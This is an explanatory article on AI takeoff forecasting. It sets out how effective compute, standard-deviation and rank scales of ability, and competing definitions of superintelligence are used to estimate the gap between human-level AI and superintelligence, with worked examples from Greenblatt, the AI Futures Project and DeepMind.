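# How Far Is Superintelligence from Human-Level AI? Measuring the Gap in Effective Compute

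## Effective compute and the gap after human-level AI

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" is the period during which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task is usually called artificial superintelligence (ASI), though forecasters draw the exact line in different places. The length of takeoff depends partly on the size of the gap between human-level AI and ASI. ASI could follow within months if AI that matches the best experts is already most of the way there, but people may get years to adjust if the gap is large.

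Several takeoff models measure the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence by how much more computation developers would need to get from one to the other if they kept building AI in the same way. Other measures work less well. Test scores stop at 100%, and new AI benchmarks often stop separating good systems from better ones within a year or two. IQ ranks a person relative to other people, so it helps little with a system far more capable than any of them. The number of years between the two depends on how much money and talent companies devote to the problem.

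### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while producing a model. The usual count is in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Software efficiency is how much performance a training method extracts from each of those operations. Better algorithms raise it, and so do better data and training techniques, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks such trends). Effective compute is the product of the two:

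effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Suppose a lab trains its next model on three times as many chips as the last one, for the same length of time, using methods that are four times as efficient. The new model has 3 × 4 = 12 times the effective compute. The chips performed three times as many operations, but the model is as good as one trained with the old methods on twelve times as many.

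An algorithm can only be "four times as efficient" relative to an older one, so effective compute needs a base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses 2020, so one operation with 2025 software might count as ten 2020 operations. This puts improvements in chips and algorithms on a single scale. But it assumes that *some* quantity of compute would have been enough to build human-level AI with 2020 methods, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. Davidson lists this assumption among the framework's limits. Another weakness is that the same algorithmic advance can be worth more at large scale than at small, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports.

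"Effective compute" has a second meaning in recent economics. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the term for the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply by *running* finished models, measured in human researchers. That measure is sensible for a different question, but estimates of the gap to superintelligence use the training sense.

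### Orders of magnitude, percentiles and standard deviations

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Two OOMs are a hundredfold increase, six are a millionfold, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. OOMs are logarithmic, so when factors multiply, their OOMs add. In the example above, three times the chips is 0.48 OOMs and four times the efficiency is 0.60 OOMs, for a total of 1.08.

Ability needs its own scale. The median member of a profession is the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by skill. A percentile is the share of the group that someone outperforms, so a programmer at the 84th percentile is better than 84% of programmers. Percentiles distinguish poorly between people at the top. In a field of two million, 2,000 people are above the 99.9th percentile, and the best of them may be far more skilled than the worst.

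The standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely a group spreads around its average, handles the top end better. If skill follows a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the middle. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, works out what each further SD means in a profession of two million:

| SDs above the median | Standing in the profession |
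|---|---|
| 0 | rank 1,000,000 |
| 1 | rank 300,000 (84th percentile) |
| 2 | rank 50,000 (98th percentile) |
| 3 | rank 2,700 (99.9th percentile) |
| 4 | rank 63 |
| 5 | just above the best person |

The same table converts the percentile an AI would reach among the humans in question into a number of SDs above their median. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, relies on this conversion. This method assumes a normal distribution, and the result depends heavily on the comparison group, since an AI 3 SDs above the median adult may be ordinary among professional mathematicians.

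With ability measured in SDs and effective compute in OOMs, the size of the gap is the number of SDs that AI still has to gain divided by the number it gains per OOM (the ability rate, *s*). If superintelligence lies 6 SDs above the best experts, the gap is 6 OOMs (a millionfold increase in effective compute) at 1 SD per OOM, but only 2 OOMs (a hundredfold increase) at 3 SDs per OOM. Estimates of *s* that differ by a factor of three therefore imply compute requirements that differ by a factor of 10,000.

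### Davidson's gap is a different one

The well-known figure of 4 OOMs in the takeoff literature measures the gap leading up to human-level AI, not the gap after it. It comes from Davidson's report for the philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy. Davidson compared AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with AI that can readily perform all of them as well as a human professional. The "effective FLOP gap" is how much more effective compute it takes to train the more capable system. Davidson's best guess was 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. In the accompanying simulation, training with 2020 methods takes 10³² FLOP for the 20% system and 10³⁶ FLOP for the full one.

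That gap ends at about human level, where the gap to superintelligence begins. Some of the evidence about its size doesn't apply to the later gap. Davidson could set an upper bound on the earlier gap: if full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁷ would still fall short of the 20% mark, then the gap is less than 9 OOMs. Nobody has an independent estimate of what superintelligence takes to train, so the later gap has no comparable bound. Davidson also lowered the estimate somewhat because businesses struggle to hand over a fifth of a job without reorganising the rest, so AI that can easily take over that fifth may already be close to doing the whole job. This workplace difficulty has no bearing on how hard it is to go from excellent to superhuman.

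Davidson guesses that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year, mainly because the new AI systems would multiply the labour going into software research more than tenfold, but adds that this question was not the report's main focus. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about Davidson's simulation. The simulation continues past full automation, as does GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, but neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to have designed their model to handle that period well. A numerical estimate of the gap after human-level AI therefore has to come from another source.

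### Distance, speed and duration

What does carry over from Davidson's report is the arithmetic:

duration (years) = distance (OOMs) ÷ average speed (OOMs per year)

Davidson's simplest version leaves out AI's help with AI research. Effective compute in the largest training run first grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. The average is roughly 0.5 OOMs a year, so 4 OOMs take about 8 years. The full simulation, which adds some frictions and lets AI speed up the research, covers the same 4 OOMs in about 5 years.

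Redwood Research estimates that effective compute ordinarily grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At that pace, a gap of 2 OOMs after human-level AI would take 20 months to cross, and a gap of 8 OOMs would take nearly seven years. Hardly anyone expects the ordinary pace to hold after human-level AI, since AI would be doing the research. Redwood Research's median guess is 6 OOMs in the first year after full automation, equivalent to five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

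How good are the numbers for speed? Training compute is in decent shape: according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs. Software efficiency is much messier, because nobody can observe it directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score and fitted the following relation:

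capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute raises the score, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from families of models that share a recipe but differ in size, which gave 0.168 on average, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about 6. However, the estimates of *k* varied widely across the three model families, and estimates of the yearly improvement ranged from none to fiftyfold.

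Other estimates of software progress vary just as widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites one estimate of 3 times a year for pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, and another of 10 times a year for the entire process, but cautions that compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a published range of 3 to 60 times a year. Training compute adds another 0.7 OOMs a year, so effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year if software progress is 3 times a year, 1.7 if it is 10 times, and about 2.5 if it is 60 times. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers.

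Even so, speed is better known than distance, because anyone can measure speed again next year and correct the mistake. Davidson's settings had software efficiency doubling only every two and a half years. The AI Futures Project notes that compute and algorithms both advanced faster than the settings implied, and newer data move the model's forecast for human-level AI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The speed during takeoff is still a forecast, but it starts from a measured value. No observation has corrected the distance in this way, because no general system has crossed it.

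Measuring capability more carefully still leaves the size of the gap unknown. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and their fitted slope implies that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds about 0.39 points. That line can be extended indefinitely, but no score on the scale marks superintelligence, and Ho and colleagues concede that even the meaning of a score of 3 is unclear. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), likewise says that growth in compute has been steady enough to extrapolate, but that the resulting gains in capability are hard to predict.

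### Human level is a profile

It is also hard to say when AI reaches human level, because its abilities are uneven. By late 2026, AI had proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, a result that had eluded mathematicians for decades. It had also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues mention both feats but judge current models not general enough to count as human-level, citing weaknesses in learning continually from experience, handling very long contexts and planning robustly. Performance can differ even between two technical fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

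"Human-level" describes a mix of abilities, some already beyond the best humans and others well short of them, so AI will not pass every human benchmark at the same time. Modelers therefore measure the gap from one milestone, often the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research. Redwood Research expects that by then, AI that is merely competitive with top experts in a profession may be radically superhuman at some of the profession's subtasks. If superintelligence means surpassing humans at virtually everything, AI reaches it only when the slowest skills to improve pass the human level. A single figure in OOMs averages over skills that may need very different amounts of effective compute.

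To estimate the distance anyway, modelers use anchors, which are observable quantities that might scale in a similar way. The gap in ability between typical human experts and the best ones can be used to define an equal gap above the best. Comparing brain sizes across primates and among people provides a natural experiment in how extra computing hardware affects intelligence. Game-playing programs have gone from amateur strength to far beyond the world champions in chess and Go, which shows how much compute that improvement took in at least a few narrow domains. Successive language models have been tested on exams that people also take, and dividing the gain between generations by the growth in effective compute gives a direct if noisy estimate of *s*.

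## How superintelligence is defined as a distance above the best humans

The size of the gap depends first on where superintelligence begins, and many definitions leave that open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Readers can accept this definition whether they take "greatly" to mean somewhat better than the best living physicist or beyond anything a physicist could follow.

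This vagueness affects forecasts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an expert survey from more than a decade earlier, in which researchers estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answers were 10% and 75%. But the 30-year figure was 90% among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence and only 50% among a group of leading AI researchers. Some of that disagreement is presumably about speed and some may be about the meaning of "greatly", but we can't tell from the answers how much is due to each.

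Definitions that give a distance can differ greatly. The philosopher Chalmers suggested in *The Singularity* (2010) that superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. At the other extreme, the Second Thoughts blog essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a stage at which AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. If a takeoff model used that stage as its endpoint, the modeled takeoff could end almost as soon as it began.

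### Twice the gap between the median and the best

The AI Futures Project puts the far end somewhere between those extremes and measures it by differences between people. Two of its members, Kokotajlo and Lifland, published the first version of this measure in *Takeoff Forecast* in April 2025. They begin with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster. A company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has the same speed and number of copies but is far more skilled. The gap in skill between SAR and SIAR is twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best.

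Kokotajlo and Lifland measure these distances on a logarithmic scale of the value of a researcher's labour, so equal distances are equal ratios. If the best researcher's work is worth *k* times the median researcher's, then a SIAR, which is twice that distance above the best, does work worth *k*² times the best researcher's and *k*³ times the median's. With *k* = 4, a SIAR's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's and 64 times the median's.

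The definition also describes this distance as "2 doublings more" than the distance from the median researcher to the best, which makes a SIAR worth 4*k* times the best researcher. That equals *k*² only if *k* is 4. If the best researcher is worth ten median ones, a SIAR is worth 40 times the best using the doublings and 100 times using the squared ratio.

ASI extends the comparison to every cognitive task, and from one company's staff to whole professions. The forecasters estimated that if only humans improved the software and training compute didn't grow, getting from SAR to SIAR would take 19 years of work, and getting from SIAR to ASI would take another 95, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to a million years for the second step.

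In December 2025 the AI Futures Project dropped the requirement for 30-fold speed and numbers and replaced the value of labour with standard deviations as its measure. SAR now has to match the best researcher's research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It also has to do all of the company's coding, and to do both on a few percent of the company's compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe SAR as the point at which a company would rather fire its researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

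| Milestone | Required ability |
|---|---|
| SAR | Matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research |
| SIAR | Exceeds the best researcher at an AI company by twice the gap between that company's median researcher and its best |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the median professional and the best, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

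For the two general milestones, "virtually all" means 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The AI gets three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

The "twice the gap" rule works in four steps:

1. Imagine drawing people without end from the process that produced the comparison group, such as the research staff of the same AI company on many parallel Earths.
2. Find the share *p* of those people whom the AI outperforms.
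3. Convert *p* into SDs above the median: *s* = Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
4. The AI qualifies once (*s*_AI − *s*_top) = 2 × (*s*_top − *s*_median).

Here *s* is a position on the ability scale, not the ability rate. The median is at 0 SDs, so the last line simplifies to *s*_AI = 3 × *s*_top, which means the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is.

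In a company of 1,000 researchers, the best one is better than about 99.9% of the people that hiring process could produce, which is 3.1 SDs above the median. SIAR is three times as far above the median, at about 9.3 SDs. A normal distribution puts roughly one person in 10²⁰ that high, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. In a profession of 2 million, the best person is about 5 SDs up, so ASI is at about 15. One person in 10⁵⁰ would reach that level, and 10⁵⁰ is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. These rarities are very sensitive to small changes in the SD figures. The best of 2 million is at 4.9 SDs, and rounding that to 5 makes the ASI-level human more than a hundred times rarer.

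The April and December rules agree if every additional SD multiplies the value of someone's work by the same factor. In the company of 1,000 with *k* = 4, each SD would multiply that value by about 1.57, and an AI at 9.3 SDs would be worth 64 median researchers, as before. If returns to skill diminish above the best humans, an AI could pass the December test and still fail the April one.

### What a percentile means at 15 SDs

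Ryan Greenblatt uses the same picture of many Earths in an essay for Redwood Research. In a profession of 2 million people, someone 5 SDs above the median is about the best that two Earths would produce. Finding someone at 6 SDs would take 500 Earths, and at 7 SDs, 400,000. Continuing the calculation to 15 SDs gives around 10⁴⁴ Earths.

Human ability probably reaches its limit well below 15 SDs. Greenblatt guesses that the limit is about 7 to 9 SDs above a profession's median, barring aggressive genetic engineering, because human brains face physical constraints. If that is right, an AI could outperform every person on every Earth and still be far short of 15 SDs. Its percentile would be exactly 100, which a normal distribution converts to an infinite number of SDs, so the procedure would give it the same score as a vastly better AI.

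"15 SDs" has a meaning only if the scale extends beyond the human range. Greenblatt extends it explicitly, by supposing that some underlying driver of ability is normally distributed among humans and that more effective compute pushes it to values no human could reach. This assumption is reasonable, but it changes what the number means. ASI is then three times as far from the median human as the best human is, and there are no people in the last two-thirds of that distance.

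### Rank order or standard deviations

Another way to extend human differences is by rank. Going from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement in rank, and so is going from 100th to 10th. A tenfold improvement on first place means matching the best engineer on ten Earths. Greenblatt guesses that each OOM of effective compute improves an AI's rank 20-fold. The equivalent guess on the SD scale is 1.2 SDs per OOM, with "huge error bars".

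These guesses match at about 1.5 SDs above the median, where gaining 1.2 SDs improves someone's rank by a factor of roughly 20. They diverge higher up because a bell curve thins out increasingly fast. Moving from 1 SD to 2 takes someone past about five in six of the people ahead, while moving from 3 SDs to 4 takes them past nearly 98%.

Starting from the best person in a profession of 2 million, the number of Earths needed to find a human equal to the AI grows like this:

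| OOMs beyond the best human | Earths, at 20× in rank per OOM | Earths, at 1.2 SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 900 |
| 2 | 400 | 3 million |
| 3 | 8,000 | 50 billion |
| 6 | 64 million | about 10²⁷ |

If *E* is effective compute in OOMs, the share of people ahead of the AI shrinks roughly as 10^(−*aE*) on the rank scale and as 10^(−(*aE*)²) on the SD scale, with a different constant *a* for each. The two scales differ so much in the bottom row because the SD scale's exponent is squared.

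The position of ASI also depends on the choice of scale. Going from the median of 2 million people to the best is a millionfold improvement in rank. Going twice that distance beyond the best, in logarithms, leads to the best person on a trillion Earths, who would be at about 8.8 SDs. So "twice the gap" puts ASI at 8.8 SDs if the gap is measured by rank and at 15 if it is measured in SDs. Chalmers anticipated that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. Chalmers therefore accepted only measures that fit intuitive judgements of intelligence reasonably well. This rules out absurd scales, but both rank and SDs seem to meet the requirement.

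Greenblatt prefers SDs overall, but near the top of the human range the SD scale seems to predict faster progress than AI has historically made, so rank may fit better there. Above the human range, Greenblatt thinks the rank scale predicts progress that is too slow, and gives Go as an example. The best Go program that developers could train today with 10²⁵ operations might be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute past the point where programs began to beat the best human. Greenblatt expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

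How strongly that favours SDs depends on how many OOMs the program is past the best human. In the example profession of 2 million, the best of a billion Earths is 2.6 OOMs past the best human on the SD scale and 6.9 on the rank scale. If the program is 3 OOMs past, the rank scale predicts far too little improvement per OOM, but at 8 OOMs it could also account for the result. Greenblatt suspects, though, that *no* number of Earths would produce a human who could win, in which case the rank scale fails regardless of the number of OOMs.

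### Which humans count

Any definition that uses the spread among humans depends on which humans are included. Under the December rule, SIAR is at 7.0 SDs for a company of 100 researchers, 9.3 for 1,000 and 11.2 for 10,000. The same AI could therefore qualify as superintelligent at a small company but not at a larger one.

The threshold also depends on luck, because it is three times the distance between the median and a single person, the best researcher. If a company's 1,000 researchers are random draws from a normal distribution, there is about an 80% chance that the best of them is between 2.8 and 3.7 SDs above the median, which would put SIAR between 8.5 and 11.1 SDs.

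Companies don't hire at random. Greenblatt's rough guess is that the median employee at an AI company is 1.5 SDs above the median of a broader field of 2 million people, and that the few best researchers are 4.5 SDs above it. The gap between them is 3 SDs. SIAR is twice that gap above the best researchers, or 10.5 SDs above the field's median. Applying the same rule to the whole field gives about 15 SDs. The company-based figure is lower because selective hiring raises the company's median much more than its maximum, which shrinks the gap that the rule doubles.

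Hiring better human researchers can even lower the bar for superintelligence in absolute terms. Suppose a company picks its 1,000 researchers at random from everyone at least 1 SD above the field's median. Its median researcher is at 1.4 SDs and its best at 3.6, which puts SIAR at 8.0 on the field's scale. If the company instead hires only from above 2 SDs, its median rises to 2.3 and its best to 4.1, but SIAR falls to 7.7.

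The AI Futures Project's conversion through percentiles avoids this reversal because it assumes that the company's staff form their own bell curve, whatever the hiring cutoff. With the same two cutoffs, it puts SIAR at 9.5 and then 9.7 on the field's scale. But staff selected by a cutoff don't form a bell curve. Although both methods apply the rule of twice the gap, their results for the same company differ by 1.5 to 2 SDs.

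Differences in training and profession size cause similar problems for the definition of ASI, which requires an AI to clear the bar at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a specialty with 5,000 practitioners, the best person is about 3.5 SDs above the median, so the bar is at 10.6 SDs, well below the 15 for a profession of 2 million. If a field has many poorly trained members, its median is lower and the gap between the median and the best person is wider, so the same AI is further from qualifying.

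To keep rare specialties from getting an easier standard just because few people chose them, the AI Futures Project defines its "median professional" as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained professionally for the job. Every task then has the same comparison population.

This fixes the inconsistency between professions, but modelers now have to guess the median, because nobody can observe how well millions of former test-takers would translate poetry or design turbines after years of training. The new standard is probably also harder to meet. Most SAT-takers have no special aptitude for any given profession, so the hypothetical median is likely to be below the real one, which widens the gap. The project's wording also redefines only the median. If the best human is still the best person working in the field, the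 rule compares people from two different populations. Drawing the best human from the enlarged pool too would avoid this, but that person may be someone who never entered the profession, which would make the standard harder still.

Even for real people, the required measurements are scarce. In an essay on superstar AI researchers, Epoch AI finds no good way to quantify researcher quality, because the available tests contain small, isolated tasks, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code. Measured differences between experts give only a rough idea of the gap between the median and the best.

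### Definitions that don't use human spread

Some definitions compare AI with experts but ignore how much experts differ. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts superintelligence at the top of a ladder of AI levels, where an AI must keep improving itself and must outscore teams of experts in every family of tasks by a standardised margin, for example 2. This margin is in *standard errors*, which measure how precisely a test has established the AI's lead, rather than in standard deviations (SDs). Suppose the AI's lead varies from task to task with an SD of 10 points. An average lead of 2 points then meets the margin with 100 tasks, but 0.2 points is enough with 10,000. An AI that is barely better than the experts could therefore meet the margin on a long enough test, so the margin doesn't measure how far above them it is.

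*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to human baselines altogether. Systems that learn through self-play or large-scale search can pass human performance without imitating anyone, and the possible skills are endless, so the paper proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. Its target is a system that can learn to beat humans at anything they do, as well as learn useful tasks that humans can't. The paper doesn't specify by how much the system must beat humans.

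In a June 2026 Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues use a more demanding definition. They define ASI as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything people do. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. ASI has to beat that group reliably and do it perhaps ten times faster.

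The definition limits humans to 2010 technology because people can do more with better tools. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem. The report also considers calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. It rejects this version partly because the bar may be much higher, since people who use AI well might keep improving its performance long after AI had surpassed unaided experts.

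This definition changes both where the gap starts and where it ends. Genewein and colleagues start from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches the median human at most cognitive tasks, so their path from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI) includes the progress from median human to top expert. The AI Futures Project's path from superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to ASI starts later, when AI already matches top experts in AI research.

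At the far end, DeepMind counts a collective of millions of copies as a single ASI, so numbers and speed can make up for quality. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years over the decade. Greenblatt guesses that a company whose AI has just automated AI research could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Those copies would put in 200,000 person-years in about ten weeks. If they coordinated as well as the humans, they might already meet DeepMind's standard within AI research, before improving by even one SD. They would still have to meet it in virtually every other field, where Greenblatt expects them to start out weaker. By the AI Futures Project's standard, which measures the quality of the individual researcher, they would have almost the whole distance left to cover.

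## What tenfold more effective compute buys in copies, speed and quality

A company that makes its AI software ten times as efficient can use the gain to run more copies of the AI on the same chips, make each copy work faster, or train a more capable AI. Bostrom's three types of superintelligence correspond to these uses. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, a collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice.

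Only a gain in quality moves an AI up a scale measured in SDs. The number of SDs gained per OOM therefore depends partly on how much of each OOM the company uses to improve quality, so no single number converts effective compute into ability.

### How a training gain turns into copies or speed

Effective compute measures training, but a training gain can also reduce the compute needed to run AI. Suppose a lab can now match its old model with a tenth of the training compute. It can use as much compute as before to train a better model, or use a tenth as much to train a smaller model that is as capable as the old one. When developers scale up model size and data together, model size grows with roughly the square root of training compute, so the smaller model can be about a third the size of the old one, and about three times as many copies fit on the same chips.

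It also matters whether the gain comes from algorithms or chips. A lab that trains on ten times as many chips gets a model about three times as large, and each copy takes about three times as much compute to run. Better algorithms can improve ability by the same amount without making the model larger. The estimates below assume the gain comes from algorithms.

Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many: AI and Increasing Returns* gives an example of the choice between copies and training. A company spends 10²⁶ FLOP on training a model and another 10²⁶ on running it. With an extra 10²⁶ FLOP, it could run twice as many copies and double its output. It could instead put the extra compute into training, which would also double output because a better-trained model does the same work with less running compute. If the company doubles both training and running compute, its output quadruples.

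AI companies already charge extra for speed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an optional fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). A customer with a fixed budget could run a fifth as many copies at once, each 2.5 times as fast, and get half as much text in total.

### Greenblatt's split

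Greenblatt's June 2025 essay for Redwood Research proposes that each OOM of effective compute buys all of the following:

- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- either a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals or about 1.2 SDs of ability

The 1.2 SD figure comes mostly from comparing successive language models on human tests. Greenblatt presents this combination of copies, speed and quality as a speculative guess at what is achievable, and doesn't claim it is the best one.

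Even a company that wants superintelligence has reason to pursue more copies, partly because many algorithmic advances make AI cheaper or faster without making it any smarter. Ignoring those advances would gain the company little in quality. Greenblatt guesses that putting all the effort into ability would raise the gain from 1.2 SDs per OOM to perhaps 1.3 or 1.4. Over 6 OOMs, that adds 0.6 to 1.2 SDs, but the company gives up a roughly 4,000-fold increase in the amount of work its AIs can do.

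Some research tasks also benefit more from having more copies of an AI than from having a smarter one. If a company wants to go through several generations of AI in a year, it has to keep each training run short, which favours smaller and faster models along the way.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* supports a mixed strategy on different grounds. If ten times more training compute cuts the compute needed to run the model tenfold, an equal split between training and running the model minimizes the total compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If only about three times more training compute (half an OOM) achieves the same reduction, the best split is two thirds for training and one third for running the model.

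### Six orders of magnitude, worked through

Greenblatt's example begins when AI can fully automate AI research, meaning that progress would slow by less than 5% if all but five or ten of the humans left the company. At that point the company has 20,000 copies of the AI, each running at 50 times human speed and ranking about tenth among human AI researchers. In similar professions, each copy would rank about hundredth once it had time to adapt.

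The speed of 50 times human is the product of four guesses. Working around the clock without tiring gives a factor of 3, raw speed gives 5, and better coordination gives 2. Another factor of 2 comes from varying the compute spent on each step and handing some of the work to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50 for fear of overestimating. So a copy "at 50 times human speed" thinks only about 5 times as fast as a person, and the rest of its advantage comes from working longer hours and more efficiently.

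Multiplying copies by speed gives the work of 1 million human researchers. Six OOMs of effective compute then multiply the number of copies by 3⁶ = 729 and their speed by 1.25⁶ = 3.8, which Greenblatt rounds to 1,000 and 4. Ability rises by 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SDs, or by a factor of 20⁶ = 64 million in rank.

| | At full automation | After 6 more OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed relative to a human | 50× | 200× |
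| Equivalent number of human-speed workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| AI research, in SDs | 0.5 below the best human | 6.7 above the best human |
| Other research fields, in SDs | 1 below the best human | 6.2 above the best human |
| AI research, by rank | 10th best | best on 6.4 million Earths |
| Other research fields, by rank | 100th best | best on 640,000 Earths |

Without rounding, the total is 2.8 billion workers rather than 4 billion, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The company can also replace 200 human-speed AI workers with one that works 200 times as fast, which it couldn't do with human workers.

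The SD and rank versions of the ability gain are about equal at first, because in a profession of 2 million, the tenth-best person is about half an SD below the best and the hundredth-best is about 1 SD below. After 6 OOMs, the two versions differ greatly. In research fields other than AI, it would take around 10²² Earths to produce a person as able as the AI on the SD version, compared with 640,000 on the rank version.

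The choice of scale matters much less for the distance to ASI. An AI that starts at 4 SDs, the level of the hundredth-best person, needs 11 more to reach the AI Futures Project's bar of 15, which takes 9.2 OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM. On the rank scale, going from hundredth place to the best of a trillion Earths is a 10^14-fold improvement, which takes 10.8 OOMs at 20-fold per OOM. The rank scale predicts much less impressive AI after 6 OOMs, but it also sets a lower bar for ASI, so the two differences nearly cancel.

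Six OOMs aren't enough to reach ASI on either version, but on the SD version they take the AI past the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) milestone. With Greenblatt's figures for an AI company's staff, that milestone is at 10.5 SDs, and the AI reaches 11.7 SDs in AI research.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses Greenblatt's multipliers for copies and speed but estimates a larger gain in ability. Its scenario starts with 30,000 AIs that match top human experts and run at 30 times human speed, and ends with 30 million AIs at 120 times human speed. Each of the final AIs exceeds the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. If that gap is 3 SDs, as Greenblatt guesses for an AI company, the gain is 9 SDs, or 1.5 SDs per OOM. If the gap is 5 SDs, the figure for a whole profession, the gain is 15 SDs, or 2.5 SDs per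 OOM.

### Can copies replace quality?

Multiplying 20 million by 200 treats all work as interchangeable. Whether it is depends on the task.

Some tasks divide well among many agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two efforts by Anthropic to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Dozens of AI agents took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens on the first attempt, while a team of 1,000 took 28.7 hours and a third as many tokens on the second. The second team also had a newer model and 47 lemmas from the first attempt, so its size doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the task is close to ideal for a large team, because the proof breaks into thousands of small statements that a computer can check separately.

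How easily a project can be split among agents may change from one stage to the next. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and this was effectively a single huge test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. They didn't make progress again until Carlini used an existing compiler for most of the files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part of the kernel.

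Controlled experiments show the same pattern. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving each the same total compute. The best teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a question. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Because total compute was fixed, adding agents left less for each one. This makes the experiment a harsher test of teams than Greenblatt's example, where extra copies don't reduce the compute each one gets.

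Problems that need long chains of reasoning are hard for parallel copies even when the copies don't have to coordinate. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that on some problems about whether points in a network are connected, one long chain of reasoning is worth exponentially many short ones. A short chain stops before it reaches the answer, and voting among many short chains doesn't extend any of them. *L1* (2025) likewise finds that voting among parallel attempts is almost always worse than longer reasoning for the same number of tokens, though voting does improve accuracy, sometimes by more than 10%.

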